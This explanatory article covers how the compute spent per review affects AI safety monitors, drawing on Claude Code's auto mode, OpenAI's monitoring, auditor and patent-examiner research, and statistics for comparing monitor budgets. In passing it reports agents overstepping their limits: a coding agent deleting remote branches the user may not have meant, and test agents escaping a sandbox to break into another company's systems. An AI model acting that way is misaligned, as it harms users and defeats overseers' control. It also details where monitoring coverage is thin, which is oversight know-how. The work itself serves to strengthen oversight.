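# How the compute spent on each review affects the accuracy of AI monitors

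## What a monitor does and what its compute pays for

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reviews what another AI system does and flags what looks harmful. Developers mostly use monitors on agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running shell commands, editing files or fetching web pages. For a long time, a person usually approved risky actions one at a time, but a monitor now often does that job. The monitor needs the same kind of hardware as the agent, so every review uses compute. A developer without enough compute to review everything thoroughly has to choose where to use less, and that choice affects which harmful actions get through and how many harmless ones the monitor stops.

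### One command, two models

The coding agent Claude Code has a monitor of this kind in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is hard to undo.

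In auto mode, a second model reads that command before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. It first gives a one-token answer, yes or no, on whether to block the command. It reviews the command again only if that answer is yes, this time reasoning in writing before it answers. If the answer is still yes, the command does not run, and the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

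Monitors like this are now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and team plans from August 14 and reported a test comparing the monitor with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt per session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because their own code wasn't at risk, though users in real sessions also approve 97% of permission prompts.

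### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Two rates describe how well a monitor does on the actions it reviews. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. The Claude Code monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and a catch rate of 83% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 70% to 91%.

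Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag the action if its score is above a threshold. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) built small monitors that answer with one token, 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The score is the probability the model gives to 1. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. (In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the score measures safety instead, so raising the threshold makes the monitor flag more.) In the Claude Code monitor, the instructions have an effect similar to lowering the threshold. Anthropic tells the first pass to err on the side of blocking, and that pass has a catch rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 8.5%. Adding the second pass reduces these to the 83% and 0.4% above.

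Whether 0.4% is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them is harmful. With Anthropic's error rates, the monitor would do this on average:

| | False alarms among the 999 harmless actions | Chance of flagging the harmful one | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 85 | 93% | 1% |
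| Both passes | 4 | 83% | 17% |

Someone who checked every flag from the first pass would go through some 85 harmless actions to find one harmful one. Even with both passes, about five flags in six are wrong. The last column is the monitor's precision, and it follows from the other quantities:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right, f has to fall to about b × c. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the monitor therefore needs a false alarm rate below one in a thousand.

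Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors of agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions. One of their detectors had a respectable result on the usual summary measure, scoring a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one 88% of the time. But at an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Most published tests would not reveal this. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

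*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions before an agent carries them out, does report precision at a chosen base rate. It uses 8%, the share of user queries that are malicious, because there was no closer proxy. At that base rate, a monitor must catch at least 75% of the harmful cases with a precision of at least 70% to count as informative. By the formula above, a monitor that catches exactly 75% can meet this standard only if its false alarm rate is at most 2.8%. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, the limit would be about 0.03%. Any claim that a monitor is good enough therefore depends heavily on the assumed base rate, which is usually the number developers know least about.

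The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of actions reviewed in a session. If each harmless action had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, a harmless session with 200 reviewed actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the monitor is useful, and it may well be, but false alarms alone would produce the same 10% at the 0.4% rate if every session had 26 reviewed actions, all harmless.

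The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. In Claude Code, the agent usually just tries another route. Alarms are far more disruptive in the internal monitoring described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious ones page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

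### Where the compute goes

The cost of monitoring is a product of three terms:

total compute = number of actions × coverage × cost per review

Coverage is the share of actions that get any review, and depth is the compute spent on each review. With a fixed budget and a fixed number of actions, doubling the depth halves the coverage. Any harmful action that goes unreviewed is missed. If the developer picks the actions to review at random, the share of all harmful actions that the monitor flags is coverage times catch rate, so a perfect monitor at 5% coverage still misses 95% of harmful actions.

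In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Ferrao and Kumar report that OpenAI's monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running on those evaluations.

The cost per review breaks down further. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, use the standard estimate that a language model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. Active parameters are the model's numerical weights that take part in processing that token. Leaving out a smaller term for attention, which grows with the length of the text, this gives:

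cost per review ≈ 2 × active parameters × (tokens read + votes × tokens written)

The tokens a monitor reads are its instructions and the record of what the agent did. That record grows with every action, so a monitor that rereads it all at each check is soon reading mostly text it has already processed. Prefix caching avoids this by storing the computed state of the earlier text, so that the monitor processes only what is new. In a test on 96 agent records, Ferrao and Kumar found that caching made checking every action 3.7 times faster for their 27-billion-parameter monitor and 1.9 times faster for their 4-billion-parameter one.

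Most of the tokens a monitor writes are reasoning. The formula counts written and read tokens equally, which understates the time writing takes in practice, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but must write them one at a time. The records in that test averaged 12,430 tokens, far more than a typical rationale, but the base models still took about ten times as long when they wrote a rationale before their score as when they gave the score directly.

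A vote is one of several independent runs of the same monitor on the same action. If the runs share a cached reading of the record, adding votes multiplies only the compute spent on writing. A larger model uses more compute for both reading and writing. At the API prices that Ferrao and Kumar quote, a million input tokens cost 3 cents for the 4-billion-parameter base model and 19.5 cents for the 27-billion-parameter one.

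A developer who has to save compute can therefore do any of the following:

- **Review fewer actions.** Claude Code already does this by rule. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a call to the monitor.
- **Read less of the record.** Anthropic strips out the agent's prose and tool outputs, mainly so that neither can talk the monitor round. Putting them back made the monitor worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions, so less reading does not always mean less accuracy.
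- **Use a smaller model**, which may follow a long or subtle record less well.
- **Shorten the reasoning**, in the extreme case to a single yes or no.
- **Take fewer votes**, and accept more of the chance variation between runs.

The first lowers coverage without changing the quality of the remaining reviews. The other four lower depth, which can change both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

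### What a fifth of the agent's compute can buy

In August 2026 OpenAI said that its monitoring overhead was "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and that it varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The monitored compute includes all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations with tools for models at or above the capability of its Sol model, and all use of the stronger Astra model with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute the overhead represents. A spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research that customers will not pay for.

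A thorough review of every action takes far more compute than that. Fayyazi and colleagues counted the arithmetic for a monitor that reads an agent's history and reasoning, then works out in writing whether the next action is authorised. They compared this with the arithmetic for the agent's own turn, meaning the new text the agent reads and everything it writes to produce one action. The last column below divides OpenAI's 20% by the cached figure to give the coverage that budget would allow.

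| Agent | Type | Cost of one review, in agent turns, with caching | Without caching | Coverage at a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | dense | 4.0 | 7 | 5% |
| Muse | dense | 7.7 | 16 | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4 | mixture-of-experts | 41.2 | 83 | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss | mixture-of-experts | 63.9 | 108 | 0.3% |

Most of the compute for a review goes to reasoning. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote an average of 1,823 tokens per review in a sample of 24. For a model of its size, writing those tokens takes roughly 70% to 85% of the compute for a review with caching. The agents' turns were shorter, at about 200 to 650 tokens, estimated by dividing the compute per turn by the compute per token. So the monitor processes several times as much text to judge an action as the agent did to produce it.

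The jump between the dense and the mixture-of-experts agents comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, 8 of 128 in Gemma-4 and 4 of 32 in gpt-oss, so these two agents use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. The monitor is dense and has 25.6 billion parameters, so it needs about seven times as much compute per token as they do. A mixture-of-experts monitor would narrow this part of the gap.

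The ratio would also fall if the agent were much larger than the monitor, as it may be at a frontier developer. If an agent had ten times as many active parameters as Qwen3.8 and took turns of the same length, one review would use about 0.4 times the compute of an agent turn. A 20% budget would then cover half of the actions, rather than 5%.

Even if the monitor wrote no reasoning, each review would still use about as much compute as one agent turn for the two dense agents in this group of four, and perhaps eight or nine turns for the other two. A 20% compute budget would then cover about a fifth of the dense agents' actions. Reviewing all of their actions would also require a smaller monitor or one that reads less.

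Time is a separate constraint when the monitor has to answer before the action runs. One reasoning review took 33 seconds running alone on a single H100 chip, while gpt-oss took 5.8 seconds to produce its turn and Qwen3.8 took 30 seconds. Running 24 reviews together reduced the chip time to 3.2 seconds per review, which lowers the cost but does little to shorten the agent's wait.

A probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations the agent has already computed, is at the low end of the same compute table. It needs about 56,000 to 133,000 operations per action, around a hundred-millionth of the compute for the agent's own turn, so running it on everything adds almost no compute. OpenAI's monitoring first runs detectors of this type on every token, then sends only what they flag to a review that uses more compute.

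## What happens when human reviewers have less time

Auditors, who check companies' accounts, get a set number of hours for each client, and many studies have examined what happens when those hours are cut. Time pressure seems to make auditors' judgment worse when the pressure is severe or the task leaves a lot to judgment. The evidence for a general effect is more mixed than people usually claim, and much of it consists of auditors describing their own conduct.

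*An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure* (Margheim, Kelley and Pattison, 2005) separates two forms of time pressure on auditors, tight budgets and tight deadlines. An auditor on a tight budget can still finish the job by working unrecorded hours in the evening, but an auditor facing a deadline can't add more time. A compute limit on an AI monitor is more like a deadline.

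### What auditors say they do

In *Auditor time budget pressure*, Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed practising auditors and found that "dysfunctional behaviour", which hurts the audit firm in the long run, rose sharply as time budgets came to seem unattainable. This behaviour was mainly doing worse work and hiding hours. When a budget was tight, 36% of the auditors at least sometimes cut the quality of their work to meet it, and 54% at least sometimes worked in their own time without recording it.

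*Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) reports those percentages alongside the results of a similar survey that Pierce and Sweeney ran in 1999 with 130 auditors at four large firms in Ireland. The figures had fallen to 19% and 37%, but many auditors still admitted to specific shortcuts. 43% at least sometimes accepted weak explanations from a client, and 36% biased their samples towards less troublesome items. The worst shortcut is premature sign-off, where an auditor marks a step as complete without doing the work. 24% said they did this at least sometimes, while 60% said that auditors in general did. Pierce and Sweeney think the answers about other people may be closer to the truth, though auditors may also judge their colleagues too harshly.

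The surveys are weaker evidence that time pressure causes any of this. On the same question about premature sign-off, 92% of auditors in a French survey and 75% in an American one said they never did it, against 28% in Ireland. Differences in time budgets seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. More time pressure may not always lead to more premature sign-off. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) cites a 2006 study by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan in which premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened, then fell when they became very tight. Auditors may have seen little point in faking work when they would miss the budget anyway.

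Margheim and colleagues gave each of 135 auditors one of four versions of a case about an upcoming audit. The versions cut the budget, the time to the deadline, both or neither by about 20%. The auditors then predicted how two imaginary colleagues would behave. They predicted worse behavior under either kind of pressure, which is evidence about what auditors believe rather than how they act.

### What auditors do when the clock is running

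Experiments that measure the work itself also find that time pressure harms it, though less uniformly. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (McDaniel, 1990) compared auditors who had a structured programme of detailed steps with others who had looser guidance. As time pressure rose, both groups got more done for the time they had but did the task less well.

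*How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) reports that hurried auditors with a structured programme dropped some subtasks entirely and finished the rest. Those with an unstructured programme were more likely to do part of each subtask and finish none. In the terms used for monitors, the first group cut coverage and the second cut depth.

Auditors seem to be better at deciding where to cut coverage than where to check less carefully. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, varied both the budget pressure and the risk that the accounts were wrong. They measured how inclined auditors were to test only part of a selected sample and to accept doubtful evidence. Under pressure, auditors were less inclined to cut the sample short when the risk was higher, but higher risk had no such effect on their inclination to accept doubtful evidence. The study measured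 inclination rather than behavior in completed audits, so it deserves less weight than McDaniel's result.

Mocadlo's own experiment gave experienced auditors a single time limit for two tasks. The objective task was to check that sales transactions had the right entries in the books, and the subjective task was to test whether an estimate in the accounts was reasonable. Most participants did the objective task first, and for them a shorter limit hurt performance only on the subjective task. For participants who started with the subjective task, it hurt performance equally on both. Telling auditors that the subjective task carried a higher risk did not change which task they did first or how well they performed.

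Mocadlo's explanation is that a reviewer can easily see whether someone checked the transactions, whereas a thin assessment of an estimate can look complete. Hurried auditors can therefore save time by assessing estimates less thoroughly while still technically following their instructions. Similarly, in an experiment by Braun (2000), auditors under time pressure kept up their main task of counting errors and measuring their size, but paid less attention to signs that the errors might be fraud.

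Time pressure generally lowers performance more on harder tasks. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, Bowrin and King (2010) gave 63 public accountants a simpler and a more complex task, each with its own time limit. A shorter limit did not affect performance on the simpler task but lowered it on the more complex one.

By contrast, *Effect of Time Pressure and Professional Skepticism about the Judgment and Decision-Making* (2025), an experiment with 47 early-career auditors, found that those with less time were more likely to carry out all the audit procedures. This counts against the idea that hurried auditors always skip steps. But the sample was small, and the auditors may have done each procedure superficially, which is how Mocadlo would expect hurried auditors to save time.

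### Patent examiners with less time per application

Some of the clearest evidence comes from outside auditing. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows individual US patent examiners over their careers. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, and their time per application drops suddenly when they move up a step on the pay scale.

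After such a promotion, examiners spent less time searching for earlier inventions and granted more patents, according to the legal review site Jotwell. The extra patents seem to contain more mistakes, judging by later challenges in the US and by how foreign patent offices treated parallel applications. Applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by examiners who had less time. The comparison is between the same examiner before and after promotion, so differences in ability between examiners can't explain these results, though a promotion may change more than the time allowance.

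If an invalid application is treated as the harmful case, giving examiners less time lowered the catch rate without visibly raising the false alarm rate. Frakes and Wasserman attribute this to the patent office's legal presumption that an application meets the requirements, which means that an examiner who runs out of time before finding a problem grants the patent. Deeper review can save more money than it costs. Jotwell reports one estimate that put the cost of extra examination at $660 million a year and the savings in patent prosecution and litigation at over $900 million.

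### Why some pressure can help

A few audit experiments find that mild pressure improves judgment. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) reviews this research and proposes that low to moderate pressure motivates people to concentrate harder and work faster. Beyond some point, it proposes, pressure also makes them anxious, and worry takes attention away from the task. The quality of judgment would then rise and later fall as pressure increases, following an inverted U.

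People under pressure also filter, using only part of the information in front of them, which can help or hurt their judgment. Glover (1997) found that time pressure reduced the influence of irrelevant details on auditors' judgments and made auditors more efficient without making them less effective. Choo (1995) also found that moderate pressure helped auditors ignore irrelevant cues, but under higher pressure they ignored relevant cues too and performed worse.

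Warning people about a time limit in advance also helps. Low and Tan (2011) found that auditors did better when they learned of the limit during planning, because they moved their time to the more effective tests. The benefit was larger when they were also told to devise better procedures.

The upside-down U theory may be too flexible, because its peak can be moved to fit almost any result after the fact. Pietsch and Messier expect the peak to come at lower pressure for complex tasks, and they expect experience to counteract that shift. McDaniel argued that auditors start at the top of the curve, so any added pressure makes them worse. Pietsch and Messier present most of the theory as questions for research, which is probably the right way to treat it.

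### Gathering evidence up to a bound

People tend to be less accurate when they decide faster. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces this finding to a 1911 experiment in which Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with how long they took. The leading explanation is that people accumulate noisy evidence and answer once the total for one option reaches a bound. Lowering the bound makes decisions faster but less accurate (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014, *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*).

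A card task that Becker used in 1958 illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose a viewer sees cards one at a time, each marked P or Q, and has to decide whether they come from a source with two Ps for every Q or one with equal numbers. Both sources are equally likely at the start. A P has a probability of 2/3 under the first source and 1/2 under the second, so each P multiplies the odds in favour of the first source by 4/3. Each Q multiplies them by 2/3. The viewer answers when the odds in favour of either source reach a chosen level, called the bound.

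The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the properties of this procedure in the 1940s. If e is the share of wrong answers and m is the average strength of the evidence per card, measured as a logarithm of the odds, then approximately:

average number of cards = (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e) / e) / m

In this example m is about 0.058, which gives:

| Odds at which the viewer answers | Wrong answers | Average number of cards |
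|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 78 |

A viewer who guesses without looking is wrong half the time. The first 10 cards remove 25 percentage points of error, the next 20 remove another 15, and the 48 after that remove only 9. Cutting the same number of cards therefore reduces accuracy much more when the budget is small than when it is large.

People do seem to lower their bounds when slow decisions are penalised more. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025), four people judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They won a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and tried to earn as many points per minute as possible. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers secretly began to cancel some trials when participants took too long. They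 set the deadlines so that about 10% of trials would be cancelled if nobody changed their behaviour.

All four participants sped up. Response times fell by 34% when the dots had no overall direction and by about 9% when the motion was strongest. Accuracy dropped only slightly, partly because much of the time saved came from trials where looking longer helped little. The drop was statistically significant only when the four people's data were combined. When the dots had no overall direction, there was no right answer, and the computer marked responses right or wrong at random.

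In the model that Kira and colleagues fitted to the data, the amount of evidence a participant required before answering also fell during each trial, and it fell faster when participants had more reason to answer quickly. This explains why, at a given difficulty, slower answers were less accurate on average.

People can also respond to a deadline by guessing on some trials and taking their usual care on the rest. Heitz describes experiments in which participants did this when the deadlines were tight or the task was easy, though guessing alone doesn't explain the trade-off. Average accuracy may not distinguish the two responses. In the card example, a viewer who guesses three times in eight and otherwise waits for odds of 9 to 1 is wrong 25% of the time, just like a viewer who always stops at 3 to 1. The guesser uses about 19 cards per decision, and the other viewer uses 10. Premature sign-off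 resembles guessing because some items get a full check and others get none.

### Fatigue and habit

A reviewer's judgment can also get worse even when there is plenty of time for each decision. Fatigue reduces attention over a long stretch of work, and habit makes responses automatic after many repetitions. For this reason, some auditing research treats workload separately from time pressure. Perry (2015) concluded that time pressure improved audit judgment while workload pressure did not, although the workload results were not consistently significant.

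Anthropic's August 2026 test examined this kind of decline. The 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The research vendor ran the sessions in a coding environment built for the test. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command was only text on the screen, so approving it did no harm.

Anthropic also found that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the monitor let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

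Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The monitor's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are both plausible causes of the testers' decline, and the test can't separate them. The test varied the number of earlier prompts but didn't limit the time for each decision, so it shows little about time pressure.

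The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each session contained only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who approves everything without reading may well reach a fiftieth prompt sooner than a careful tester, and Anthropic doesn't say it randomized the command's position. Anthropic also sells the product under test, and it published catch rates for this experiment without the corresponding false alarm rates. These problems are unlikely to explain so large a gap between the testers and the monitor.

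Data from real use suggests that the form of a request affects how people review it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Many plans probably need changes for reasons unrelated to safety, and most commands are harmless, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, these users evidently read some requests and push back on them.

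Many users also choose to review fewer actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

Anthropic then had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the direction of the difference matches the experiment.

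### What carries over to AI monitors

Stress and boredom have no obvious counterpart in an AI monitor. A smaller token limit doesn't make a model anxious, and there is no reason to expect it to motivate the model the way mild pressure can motivate people. The flat block rate in Anthropic's test is as expected of a system that starts each review afresh. A longer session can still cause problems, because it gives the monitor more to read.

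Signing off on skipped work is also less of a problem with AI monitors. An audit firm may never learn that an auditor skipped a step, because the same person decides what to skip and reports on the work. With a monitor, the developer decides what to cut and can count the actions the monitor reviewed and the tokens it read and wrote. These counts don't measure the quality of the review, but they keep the developer from mistaking a skipped review for a completed one.

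Like the viewer who stops after 10 cards, an AI monitor that reads less of the record has less evidence on which to base its decision. Filtering may also affect monitors and people similarly, since Anthropic's monitor also did better without some of the material it could have read. The card arithmetic fits longer reasoning and repeated votes less well, because each new card is independent evidence, whereas a monitor that reasons for longer or votes again uses the same record and may repeat the same mistake.

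The patent results also suggest checking what the monitor does when it hasn't found enough to decide, before cutting the depth of its reviews. If it lets the action through, as a hurried examiner grants a patent, shallower reviews will mostly lead to more missed harm. The first pass of Claude Code's monitor leans towards blocking instead, so cutting the second pass to save compute would mostly lead to more false alarms.

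## Measuring accuracy at several budgets

To learn what a cut in compute costs, a developer has to run the monitor at several budgets on actions that people have already labelled. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled harmful actions and labelled harmless ones.
2. Run the monitor on the same actions at every budget.
3. Reset the threshold at each budget so that the false alarm rates match.
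4. Compare the catch rates with a paired test, which looks at how each harmful action fared under both budgets.

Plotting those catch rates against the compute per review gives an accuracy curve. Where the curve is flat, the developer can reduce compute with little loss of accuracy.

### Labelled actions

The test set doesn't need a realistic mix of harmful and harmless actions, because neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate depends on the base rate. A developer can collect as many of each as possible and use the real base rate later to calculate precision.

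The harmless actions need to come from the traffic the monitor will see in use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless messages in one public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second collection. Both collections contain ordinary messages to chatbots, and the actions of coding agents may well differ more from one team to the next than these collections differ from each other.

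Real harmful actions are hard to find. Anthropic took its 52 examples from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. Synthetic examples are easier to collect, but they can also be easier to catch. The monitor that missed 17% of the 52 real actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It's safer to report results for the two kinds separately than to pool them.

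The developer should also set the thresholds on one part of the harmless actions and check the false alarm rate on the rest, because the rate automatically matches the target on the actions used to set the threshold.

### Why the threshold has to move

Cutting compute can change how readily a monitor flags actions as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 5%. The developer then shortens its reasoning without changing the threshold, and it catches 90% with a false alarm rate of 12%. The monitor may be catching more harmful actions only because it now flags more actions of every kind.

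Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell signals from noise, separates the two effects. It usually assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves with the same spread. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the example, d′ is about 2.5 at both budgets. If the developer raises the threshold at each budget until the false alarm rate is 1%, the monitor catches roughly 55% of harmful actions at both, so cutting the budget did not reduce accuracy. Resetting the threshold makes the comparison fair even if the scores don't follow bell curves, so the formula is mainly useful when only the two rates are available.

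For the two passes of Claude Code's monitor, only the rates are available. The first pass leans towards blocking, so the difference between the passes reflects caution as well as compute. The full system catches 83% of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. By the formula, the first pass would catch just under 60% at the same false alarm rate. The extra reasoning therefore seems to improve accuracy, though the estimate is rough because it relies on 52 harmful actions and an untested assumption about bell curves.

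Instructions seem to affect caution much more than accuracy. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 language models on safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions and counted the refusals. All 13 were more willing to refuse under instructions that stressed refusing than under ones that stressed answering. The type of instruction accounted for 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. These were chat models refusing requests, not monitors flagging actions. But shortening a review often means rewording the monitor's instructions, for instance to ask for one word instead of a rationale, so monitors are likely to shift in caution too.

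Comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate can reverse their ranking. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared a safety classifier with and without written reasoning. At the default threshold, reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 76.9% to 80.6%. At thresholds that kept the false alarm rate to at most 1%, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. This drawback didn't show at the default threshold because that threshold allowed a false alarm rate of 15.3% with reasoning, which is far too high for most uses.

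The developer should choose the false alarm rate before looking at the results, because which budget works best can depend on it. Another task in the same study was to spot answers that the source documents don't support. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one model caught 39% of these answers with reasoning and 52% without. At 15%, it caught 85% with reasoning and 77% without.

Other settings should stay the same across budgets, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models over 168,000 trials and found that changing the temperature altered both their caution and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

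### How many actions are enough

A monitor that raises no alarms on n harmless actions could have a false alarm rate as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent actions is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × f is about 3. So if a monitor raises no alarms on 3,000 harmless actions, we can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 0.1%. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a test needs at least about 3,000 harmless actions to show that half of the monitor's flags will be right.

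*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud by agents that spend money, includes a detector that raised no alarms on 80 harmless samples. The paper sensibly reports the detector's false alarm rate as at most 3.8%, rather than zero.

| Test result | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 false alarms in 80 harmless actions | 0% | up to 3.8% |
| 0 false alarms in 3,000 | 0% | up to 0.1% |
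| 3 false alarms in 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 40 false alarms in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 9 misses in 52 harmful actions | 17% | 9% to 30% |

The last two rows give the Claude Code monitor's results. Its miss rate is uncertain by a factor of three. If a cut in compute raised the true miss rate from 17% to 25%, a test with 52 harmful actions could easily fail to show it.

The ranges for nonzero counts use Wilson's method. The simpler textbook method, which goes about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, gives 7% to 28% for the last row. It fails badly at the extremes. If a monitor caught all 52 actions, the textbook method would give a miss rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and only Wilson's method and Bayesian methods gave ranges as reliable as they should be when the test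 was small.

### Comparing the same actions

Some harmful actions are much harder to spot than others. Running the monitor on the same actions at both budgets stops this from distorting the comparison. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, uses only the actions where the monitor's result differs between the two budgets.

Suppose a monitor catches 160 of 200 harmful actions with the larger budget and 150 with the smaller one. It catches 15 actions only with the larger budget and 5 only with the smaller one. If the budgets were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. With a test that treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of actions, the equivalent figure would be about 23%, and the developer might wrongly dismiss the smaller budget's lower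 accuracy as noise.

A rough formula gives the number of harmful actions needed:

n ≈ 8 × s / d²

Here s is the share of harmful actions on which the budgets disagree and d is the difference in catch rate. The 8 comes from the usual convention of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. In the example, s is 10% and d is 5 percentage points, so the test needs about 320 harmful actions. With separate actions for each budget, it would need about 1,100 per budget. With 52 actions and disagreement on a fifth of them, a paired test could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has a fuller version of this calculation for comparing two models.

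These figures hold only if the actions are independent, but actions from the same session usually aren't. If the monitor misreads what the user asked for, it may misjudge everything the agent does afterwards. A developer can allow for this by drawing many random samples of whole sessions from the test set and measuring how much the result varies between them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function for this.

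Testing more budgets also raises the chance of a false finding. Five budgets make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false finding. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem in technical reports that compare many models. The developer can reduce the risk by deciding in advance to compare each smaller budget only with the largest one, which leaves four tests, and then applying a standard correction such as Holm's.

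McNemar's test also treats the thresholds as fixed, although each is set from a sample. With 3,000 harmless actions and a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring harmless actions, so another sample could give a quite different threshold. To account for this uncertainty, the developer can resample the harmless sessions as well and reset the thresholds each time.

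### Scores that tie

Matching false alarm rates is only possible if the scores are fine enough. Suppose a monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 10 but in practice uses only four values:

| Score | Harmless actions (of 1,000) | Harmful actions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 8 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 150 | 12 |
| 0 | 800 | 8 |

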